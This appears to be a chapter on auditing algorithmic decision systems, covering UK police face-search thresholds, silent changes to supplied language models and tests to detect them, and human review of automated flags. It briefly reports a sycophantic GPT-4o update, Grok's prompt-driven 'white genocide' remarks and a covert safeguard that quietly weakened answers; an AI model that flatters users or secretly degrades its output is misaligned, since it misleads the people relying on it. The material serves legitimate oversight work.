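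The two percentages cannot settle the dispute, because they count every search that returned a possible match, whether or not the match was correct. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 searches. If most of those matches were wrong, the forces lost little and saved themselves work, but if many were right, they lost a valuable tool. The council could have found out by sampling the affected searches and following each one until investigators had confirmed or ruled out the candidate.

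Upgrading the software was another option besides the two thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the PND used version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. If so, an upgrade might have let forces keep more correct leads with fewer false ones.

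The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists the current threshold. The Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be below 0.85, because at 0.85 the software returned a true match in only 97.4% of searches. It could be 0.8, at which 9.9% of searches for Black women gave a false positive, or 0.75, at which 38.5% did. Readers can't determine which from the Home Office's published description, which says only that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

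Home Office ministers had known of the bias since October 2024 and received the final test report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). For more than a year, the ICO was therefore unable to examine the reversal or the reasons for it.

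### The 2026 inspection and the replacement software

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead.

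Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspection figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The figure was 56% before the council raised the threshold. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could clearer pictures, a larger database or a different way of counting. An auditor would need the threshold's history to choose between these explanations.

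As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches. This was weak evidence that none had occurred, since CaraComp notes from the inspection that police do not always record their searches. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved retrospective face search, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested it on the same pictures. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong one scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores separates them perfectly, so the software made no errors for any group. (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec, and thresholds for the two can't be compared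 directly.)

Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although only the difference by age was statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. Even so, the new algorithm is clearly better than the old one. At a threshold that gives an overall false positive rate of 2.0%, its rates are 1.5% for white subjects and 2.4% for Black subjects. The old software had a similar overall rate, 2.7%, at a threshold of 0.8, but its rates were 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

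The perfect result calls for some caution, partly because the laboratory worked out the range from the same pictures on which it reported no errors. A new set would probably narrow the range. Zero false positives in 3,914 independent searches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, but these searches were not independent, because they used pictures of only 401 people. Poor probe images would lower the scores of correct matches, and a larger database would tend to raise the highest wrong score. Both would shrink the gap between correct and wrong scores, and forces might then want a threshold below 3,052 to avoid losing leads.

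That decision would again rest with the police. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and the service will be monitored in use. The police can then consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy".

### Who may change a threshold, and on what evidence

An auditor should begin by comparing the list of accounts that can edit the threshold with the list of people who are supposed to approve changes. If a software engineer at the supplier can edit the benefits tool's threshold without the city's approval, the approval procedure offers little protection.

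The auditor should also ask what the approvers gain from a higher or lower threshold. A fraud manager with a target for errors found will prefer a low threshold, while a manager with a backlog of files will prefer a high one. Both have knowledge relevant to the decision, but neither should make it alone. For the benefits tool, the approvers could include someone responsible for the households that lose money through false flags. In an emergency, staff may need to change a threshold within hours. The procedure can allow this as long as the change expires without the full group's approval.

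The evidence for changing a threshold should include the expected numbers of false positives and false negatives on recent cases at the old and new settings, and a written judgement of how much harm each kind of error does. Staff should choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on another, because a threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. A change to the length of a top-k list should be supported by the same evidence.

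The auditor then compares that decision with what happened. If the city expected 2,700 flags at a threshold of 0.6 and got 3,500, its test cases probably differed from its live ones. The auditor cannot tell from the number of flags alone whether the change worked, as the dispute over the PND's leads shows.

### Results by group, at the live setting and around it

A report on group differences is of limited use unless it includes results at the threshold in force. The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, on a government identity service that matches faces, assesses differences "at the current system threshold". Results at nearby thresholds are also needed, because someone may change the setting before the next test. The National Physical Laboratory tested a range of thresholds and watchlist sizes for the Office of the Police Chief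 Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, and assessed fairness between groups at three of the thresholds.

To see what a single setting can miss in the benefits tool, suppose half of the 9,000 error-free applications in its test came from households with shift workers.

| | False flags at 0.7 | False flags at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift-worker households (4,500) | 540 (12%) | 1,260 (28%) |
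| Other households (4,500) | 360 (8%) | 540 (12%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 widens the gap between the groups from four percentage points to 16, and shift-worker households receive 720 of the 900 additional false flags. The city would not have learned this from a fairness report made before the change.

Auditors should be careful with findings of "no significant difference". In its PND test, the National Physical Laboratory counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, among other criteria. Almost any system would meet that criterion if the test were small enough. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white subjects, but there were too few errors to judge the difference significant. Auditors should ask how many people were in each group and what range of differences the data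 can't rule out.

### Recording and disclosing changes

The record of every change, including reversals, should contain the old and new values, when each took effect, the reason, the evidence and the approver. If the police raise a threshold one month and restore it the next, an auditor who compares the settings at the start and end of the year will see no change, even though thousands of searches ran at the higher value. The logs may show the temporary value, but they cannot show why someone chose it.

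The auditor also needs to find out who outside the organisation knew the live threshold. Regulators, and anyone else who relies on the test results, should be given that threshold and the results at that setting, including any known differences between groups, and be told about later changes that affect those results. POST has published a threshold of 0.6 for some UK police cameras that scan crowds. It used the Metropolitan Police's results at that setting to report that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Publishing the PND's threshold in the same way would let outsiders find the relevant row of the laboratory's results.

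The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the UK government's plans for a law on police use of such technology and for an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If the law doesn't require police to report changes to thresholds, the new body could be in regular contact with the police but unaware of a decision it needed to examine, as the ICO was until late 2025.

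## Auditing models supplied and changed by someone else

Unlike a police force checking its own threshold, an organisation that buys access to a language model can't look up most of the settings behind the answers, because the supplier controls them and may change them on any day. Suppose the city adds such a model to its benefits tool to summarise the letters that applicants send with their forms. If the city tested the summaries in spring and has changed nothing since, the auditor still has to find out whether the supplier has changed anything.

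### From the request to the answer

The city's software reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface), a connection over which programs exchange requests and answers. Each request contains a letter, the city's instructions and the name of a model. The supplier's router sends the request to a group of servers. The supplier may add its own instructions, and a safety filter may block the request or pass it to a different model. The servers then produce the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the city buys through a cloud platform or a reseller, that company controls some of these steps too.

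| Part | Who can change it | A change the city might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The city chooses the name; the supplier decides which model it denotes | A general name starts to denote a newer model |
| Router | Supplier or cloud platform | Some letters go to wrongly configured servers |
| System prompt | The city for its own; the supplier for anything it adds | A new instruction to be brief removes details from summaries |
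| Safety filter | Supplier | Letters that mention violence at home go to a weaker model |
| Default settings | Supplier, wherever the city set no value | The model spends less effort on each letter |
| Serving software and hardware | Supplier or cloud platform | Less precise arithmetic alters some answers |

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, divides such changes into two kinds. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the supplier changes how it delivers that model, for example by tightening the safety filter. In *product drift*, the supplier replaces or retires the named model, or redirects requests to another one. Either can make the city's spring test out of date, and a caseworker may see no difference in the answers.

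### A venture-screening audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini measured both kinds of drift by repeating one audit, which gave a language model a pitch for a language-learning tool and a short founder profile, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended a lower-ranked university in one of the same three countries. Each run of the audit tested all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, which took 5,400 calls.

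Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025, on six in September 2026 and on six in October 2026, the last time with five additional pitches. The three rounds used 248,400 calls in total. In all 16 runs with the original pitch, founders from the elite universities received more money on average. Facchini used this premium as a large, measurable effect to follow over time, and doesn't argue that it is unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor.

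By September 2026, Facchini could repeat the audit on only one of the original four models under the same name.

| Supplier | Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (version of April 2025) | Still available; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
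| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Together AI, a platform that hosts DeepSeek's models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the type of access used in the audit | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |

The remaining model, GPT-4.1, gave elite founders €16,950 more than others in 2025 and €12,966 more a year later, in response to identical prompts. Facchini expresses such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). On this scale, the premium for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

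A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gave a p-value of 0.005, so a change this large in the overall pattern would rarely arise by chance. But no single effect passed the stricter analysis, which treats the 36 names, not the 5,400 answers, as the independent units and corrects for testing nine effects at once. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the premium fell by a fifth. Five weeks later the premium was 0.38, which suggests that it ordinarily varies little between runs. For three of the other effects, however, the one-year change was at most twice the five-week change.

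The successor model differed from the original in all four pairs. With DeepSeek's new model, the premium for elite founders shifted from the amount of funding to the decision to fund. Among founders who received funding, the gap between elite and other founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who measured only the amount among funded founders again would have reported a large improvement.

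Three of the four pairs compare a 2025 run with a 2026 run, so they cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes over the year. Facchini measured both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair, and the difference in the elite premium between those two models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The sharpest change under an unchanged name was in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over five weeks between September and October 2026, although every response carried the same model label. From 8 October, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the responses. Earlier test results for Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore no longer described the model that answered those requests.

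### Notice periods and evidence anchoring

Facchini also examined the public documents and contracts of the five model suppliers and Together AI. For generally available models, the promised notice before retirement ranged from none to six months. Anthropic promises 60 days. All these periods are shorter than the year for which a bias audit counts under New York's Local Law 144. Facchini could compare promises with conduct for only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

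The promises appear in documentation, which a supplier can edit at any time. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model, and all let the supplier change or discontinue the service. Large customers may have negotiated better terms that would not appear in public documents.

Facchini proposes a theory of *evidence anchoring*, in which how long an audit result stays usable depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. The property may be peculiar to one model, such as a tendency to skip the last paragraph of long letters, or common to a whole class of models, as the preference for elite universities seems to be. The organisation that must answer for the system may control changes, or an outside supplier may. Facchini studied the case where the whole class shares the property and a supplier controls changes. In that case, the bias persists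 from model to model, but the supplier decides when the evidence about any one model expires.

Facchini sees two remedies. Auditors can test the whole class, including successive models, or suppliers can give customers back control by announcing changes, keeping versions stable and recording which model answered. An investment fund that tested the class in 2025 would have had reason to expect an elite premium from its next model. But it could not have predicted the size of the premium, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 on the same pitch in the October 2026 runs. Even the premium's direction was statistically supported in only 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The city needs to know how many summaries omit a change in earnings, so it has to test the model it uses.

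The study has other limits. Facchini formed the theory and the hypotheses about drift after collecting the first two waves of data, so those results fit the theory but don't independently confirm it. The software did not record which model was served in the first wave, so for GPT-4.1 the only evidence of what ran in 2025 is the code that sent the requests. The cause of the later change is unknown, because no one can tell from the answers alone whether the provider introduced a new filter or server setting or silently replaced the model. Each model had only one repeat run, which isn't enough to tell whether Claude's five-week jump was a lasting change or an unusually large fluctuation.

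### Changes that suppliers have acknowledged

Suppliers' accounts of faults show causes that an outside test can't identify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping faults in August and September 2025. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August in how the company distributed traffic made this worse, and the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A faulty server setting also put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

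Routing errors of this kind are hard to catch by sampling. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a sample of 100 has a 45% chance of containing no misrouted requests. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, and an auditor working in a single session might see almost all faulty answers or none. The error rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. The auditor should therefore send test requests through the deployer's own account and platform, in many separate sessions.

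Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the faults.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began to restore the older model on Monday. Within about five days, users could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt and the old one again, all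 under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour substantially without any retraining. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It had also said in February that an employee had changed the prompt without approval. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a July incident on an update to other software, which restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI held responsible, one of which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically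 correct". Checking only edits to the prompt could have missed the cause of the July incident, so the record of changes should also cover the software that assembles the prompt.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about problems with its coding product in spring 2026 to three changes in the product. The company lowered the default effort that the model spends on a task, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but it later lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models through it would have missed the decline that users of the coding product experienced.

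Safety filters can also alter answers without retraining the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's 319-page system card disclosed a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Users would not have known when it applied. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, but an average can hide a large effect on one customer. A company that builds AI training software, for example, might encounter it every day. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

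Later that month Anthropic suspended the model because of US export controls. It returned on 1 July with a new filter for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user sees a notice when this happens. It also says the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding. For biology requests the substitute is Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A test of "Fable 5" may therefore include answers from several models, depending on the subjects of the prompts.

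### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An *endpoint* is an address at which a supplier answers requests for a named model. Asking the model what it is proves little, because a system prompt can dictate the reply. The auditor has to compare many answers from each endpoint, not just one old answer with one new one, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same model will phrase a summary differently each time.

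1. Choose a set of prompts and keep their exact text and all settings fixed.
2. Send each prompt several times to the reference and to the endpoint under test. The reference can be a copy of the model that the auditor runs, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
3. Calculate a *two-sample statistic*, a number that grows as the two sets of answers become less alike.
4. Run a *permutation test*. Pool the answers, divide them again at random into two groups, recalculate the statistic and repeat. If the random divisions rarely give a value as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

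Suppose the city asks whether a certain letter reports a change in earnings, and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". In spring, four requests gave yes, yes, yes and unclear. Today they give no, no, no and unclear. A suitable statistic is

average agreement within the spring answers + average agreement within today's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two groups

Among the spring answers, 3 of the 6 pairs agree, a proportion of 0.5, and the same is true of today's answers. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from spring and one from today, only the pair of "unclear" answers agrees. The statistic is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 1/16 = 0.875. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and 4 of them give a value at least this large. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7%, just above the customary limit of 5%.

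Four answers are too few to establish even a large difference. With eight answers from each date in the same proportions, only 12 of the 12,870 possible ways to divide them between the two dates would be as extreme as the real one, and the p-value would fall to 0.09%.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops this approach for longer texts. It measures agreement by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. The test was tried in simulations on models that were *quantised* (stored with less precise numbers to save computing) or watermarked, using 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each. Its median *power*, the share of real differences that it detects, was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was much weaker at detecting a small loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

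Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Answers can differ in wording without being worse. On programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. If an audit detected a difference, the city would still have to check whether the new summaries are less accurate.

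### Newer tests and their failure rates

The test is weaker if a supplier sends only some requests, say one in ten, to a cheaper model, because most of the answers are still genuine. Honest suppliers also use different temperatures and system prompts, and an auditor who allows for these differences may miss the substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *API-TAIL* that two older methods, including an adapted form of Gao and colleagues' test, never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests once they allowed for this variation.

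Their own method uses a copy of the claimed model to score how improbable each answer is. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch. This accounts for most of the differences caused by a supplier's settings, because the settings shift all the answers together. Answers from another model tend to remain improbable at any temperature. The method counts these and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model would normally produce under legitimate settings.

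Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each endpoint. The chance of detecting a 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. The failures occurred when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, an obvious choice for a supplier that wants to save money unnoticed. In the main comparison for Alibaba's Qwen model, the test missed 67% of substitutions with short answers and 31% with long ones. When the previous release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test detected at most 7% of substitutions, even if a quarter of the requests went to it.

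The method also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The researchers treat this endpoint separately from the ordinary ones and do not class it as substitution. An auditor of the whole system would still want it flagged, because an added prompt changes the configuration.

Mei and colleagues' method requires the model's trained parameters, so a customer can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. The customer can still check whether the endpoint has changed since an earlier date. Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens they choose, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses these to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes searching for prompts on which a tiny change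 in the model greatly alters the answers, for example because "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. In its experiments, this cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. The test is cheap enough to run every day, but it is so sensitive that it will also detect many changes that make no difference to an applicant.

Resellers need closer checks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one service sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers. The researchers warn that passing a test does not prove a service always supplies the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor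 should mix them with ordinary traffic and replace some of them regularly.

### Controls for the deployer

The city should start by asking for a *pinned* version, a model name that refers to one fixed release and often includes a date. Four of the six companies in Facchini's review offer pinned versions. Four also use general names, or *aliases*, which they redirect to newer models over time. Mistral warns that this can happen without notice. If the city's software requests an alias, the auditor should report that the supplier can replace the model without any action by the city.

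For every response, the city should also record the model name requested, the name of the model that answered, any code the supplier provides to identify its server configuration, the time, the settings and a checksum of the full prompt. This record can reveal rerouting. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that when the company's filters send a suspicious request for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, the API's request logs show which model responded. OpenAI initially applied some of these checks to whole accounts, so an auditor's own account could have received a different model from the city's for the same prompt. The record can still miss some changes, because Claude's answers in Facchini's audit changed while the label stayed the same.

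Sending the same test prompts regularly can catch some of the changes that the labels miss. Each week, the city could send 25 invented letters ten times each, using its live prompt and settings, and compare the answers with those from spring. It has to save the spring answers at the time, because it can't collect them after the supplier retires the model. The city also has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, and staff may learn to ignore them. At 1%, the city would expect one every two years but would miss more real changes.

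To judge whether a change matters, the city also needs letters for which caseworkers have listed the facts a good summary must include. If the comparison prompts trigger an alarm, rerunning the model on these letters will show whether the new summaries omit more of those facts. An alarm or a retirement notice should go to whoever decides on new tests as well as to the IT department.

The city can't observe every change the supplier makes, so the auditor should check whether the contract requires the supplier to give a minimum period of notice before retiring a model, report changes to filters and default settings, name the responding model in every answer, and run the old and new versions together for a period so that the city can test them side by side. A small city may not be able to get these terms from a large supplier. The auditor should then record which changes the city has no way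 to learn about.

Suppliers have good reasons not to promise complete stability. When someone finds a way around a safety filter, waiting six months to fix it would leave every customer exposed. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, and few customers would have wanted to wait for it. Such urgency justifies changing a filter without advance notice, but suppliers should still tell customers about the change. They can do so the same day without explaining how to evade the filter.

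Pinning a model version does not fix everything that affects its output. Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a pinned model will stay the same, and even this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model. A city that runs a downloadable model on its own servers controls all of these parts, but it takes on the cost, the security work and the risk that its own software updates will change the answers.

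Pinning a version doesn't stop the supplier from retiring it either. The GPT-4.1 version in Facchini's audit was pinned, but when OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would retire that version, customers had three months to choose, test and install a replacement. If the city needs longer than that to have caseworkers check a new model's summaries, it should test a second model before the supplier retires the first, or be ready to have caseworkers read the letters themselves.

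## Auditing what people do with the output

If a supplied model fails, the city falls back on its caseworkers. Even when every model works, caseworkers use the benefits tool's flags to make decisions about people's money. According to the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against errors and bias in automated decisions. Saying that a human reviews the output implies that reviewers stop wrong outputs, and an auditor should test that claim as carefully as a claim about the model.

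### How much review changes the result

At a threshold of 0.7, the tool produced 800 correct flags and 900 false ones in testing. Suppose a household loses money whenever a caseworker upholds a flag, and caseworkers uphold 95% of correct flags and 30% of false ones. Suppose a backlog then leaves them less time for each file, and they uphold 60% of false flags.

| | Normal workload | Time pressure |
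|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld | 760 | 760 |
| False flags upheld | 270 | 540 |
| Adverse decisions | 1,030 | 1,300 |
| Share of adverse decisions that are wrong | 26% | 42% |

The model is the same in both columns. Review is still useful under time pressure, because without it each of the 900 false flags would cost a household money. But the value of review depends on two percentages that an auditor cannot measure by testing the model.

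A manager who trusts the caseworkers' review may also accept more false flags from the tool. At a threshold of 0.6, the tool produces 1,800 false flags. If caseworkers still uphold 30% of them, they make 540 wrong decisions, as many as the overworked staff make at 0.7. With 2,700 files to read instead of 1,700, they might also uphold more than 30%.

Adding a second reviewer may help little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each caseworker wrongly upholds 30% of the 900 false flags, and a flag stands only if both uphold it. If their mistakes are independent, 81 false flags are upheld (30% of 30%). If both read the same misleading screen and make the same mistakes, 270 are upheld, as with one reviewer.

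### Automation bias and the conditions of review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In a *commission error*, someone adopts a wrong output without examining it critically, as when a caseworker upholds a false flag. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The city's procedure almost guarantees omission errors, since nobody opens the unflagged files. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice even when it is correct. It may explain some of the 40 correct flags that caseworkers dismiss.

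The information on the screen affects what a reviewer can check. If it shows only a score of 0.74, a caseworker has nothing to verify, and she may read the score as a 74% chance of an error, although fewer than half of the flags in the test were correct. If it shows that the applicant declared $1,200 and the payroll file contains nothing, she can call the employer. The wording of an alert may also matter, because "Possible mismatch in earnings" gives her something to look into and "high-risk claimant" does not.

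Workload limits how much staff can check. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 1,700 flagged files takes 567 hours. If the city has only 400 hours of staff time, each file gets 14 minutes.

Staff also need the authority to disagree, and disagreeing shouldn't take much more effort than agreeing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant in the research pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any disagreement in writing to quality assurance staff. The paper presents this as a possible source of harm and does not measure how often it happens. An auditor can look for the same imbalance in the benefits tool by counting the steps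 needed to uphold a flag and to clear one.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name several conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, and enough self-control to act on her own judgement. Training affects the last two, because a caseworker who has never seen a typical false flag may not recognise one.

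### Checking that an override exists and checking that it works

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias explicitly. Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers should catch, and a caseworker who is aware of automation bias can still uphold false flags.

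*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that staff have received training and that a stop button exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a similar check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. With an empirical test, the auditor measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. The benefits tool would pass the checklist with a "clear flag" button on its screen, even if nobody had ever pressed it.

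Langer and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on empirical tests alone. The tests are expensive, need people trained in experimental methods, and may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a change of staff or a software update should trigger a new test. The researchers suggest starting with the checklist and adding an empirical test where it gives no clear answer. This order makes sense for the city, because the auditor doesn't need an experiment to find that review is ineffective if caseworkers have no way to clear a flag.

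### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised a gun alert about a 16-year-old student who had a bag of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, searches school camera images for weapons. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody is supposed to take further action if they cancel it. Other staff receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

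According to the district's timeline, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student describes officers pointing guns at him, ordering him to his knees and handcuffing him.

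Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings the following month. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that 15 people had received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The district said that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance logs.

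The reviewers in this case recognised the error within two minutes, so they would have done well in an audit that only measured how well they judged images. The failure came afterwards, when someone acted on an alert without knowing that others had cancelled it. Davis and colleagues write that aerospace audits look for a similar fault, in which a system does not alert the relevant people to a problem and a manageable failure becomes a major incident.

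The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", and The Banner explains that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. It could still produce more false alerts for Black students, because error rates can differ between groups even when race is not an input, as they did in the UK's face searches. An auditor would need to count false alerts by group to find out. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

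On 17 November 2026, four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* (2026). Some of their claims go beyond the official findings. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The lawyers' case page, *Omnilert*, also alleges that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error before forwarding the alert, and that the principal later sent the resource officer a screenshot of the alert without checking that it was still active.

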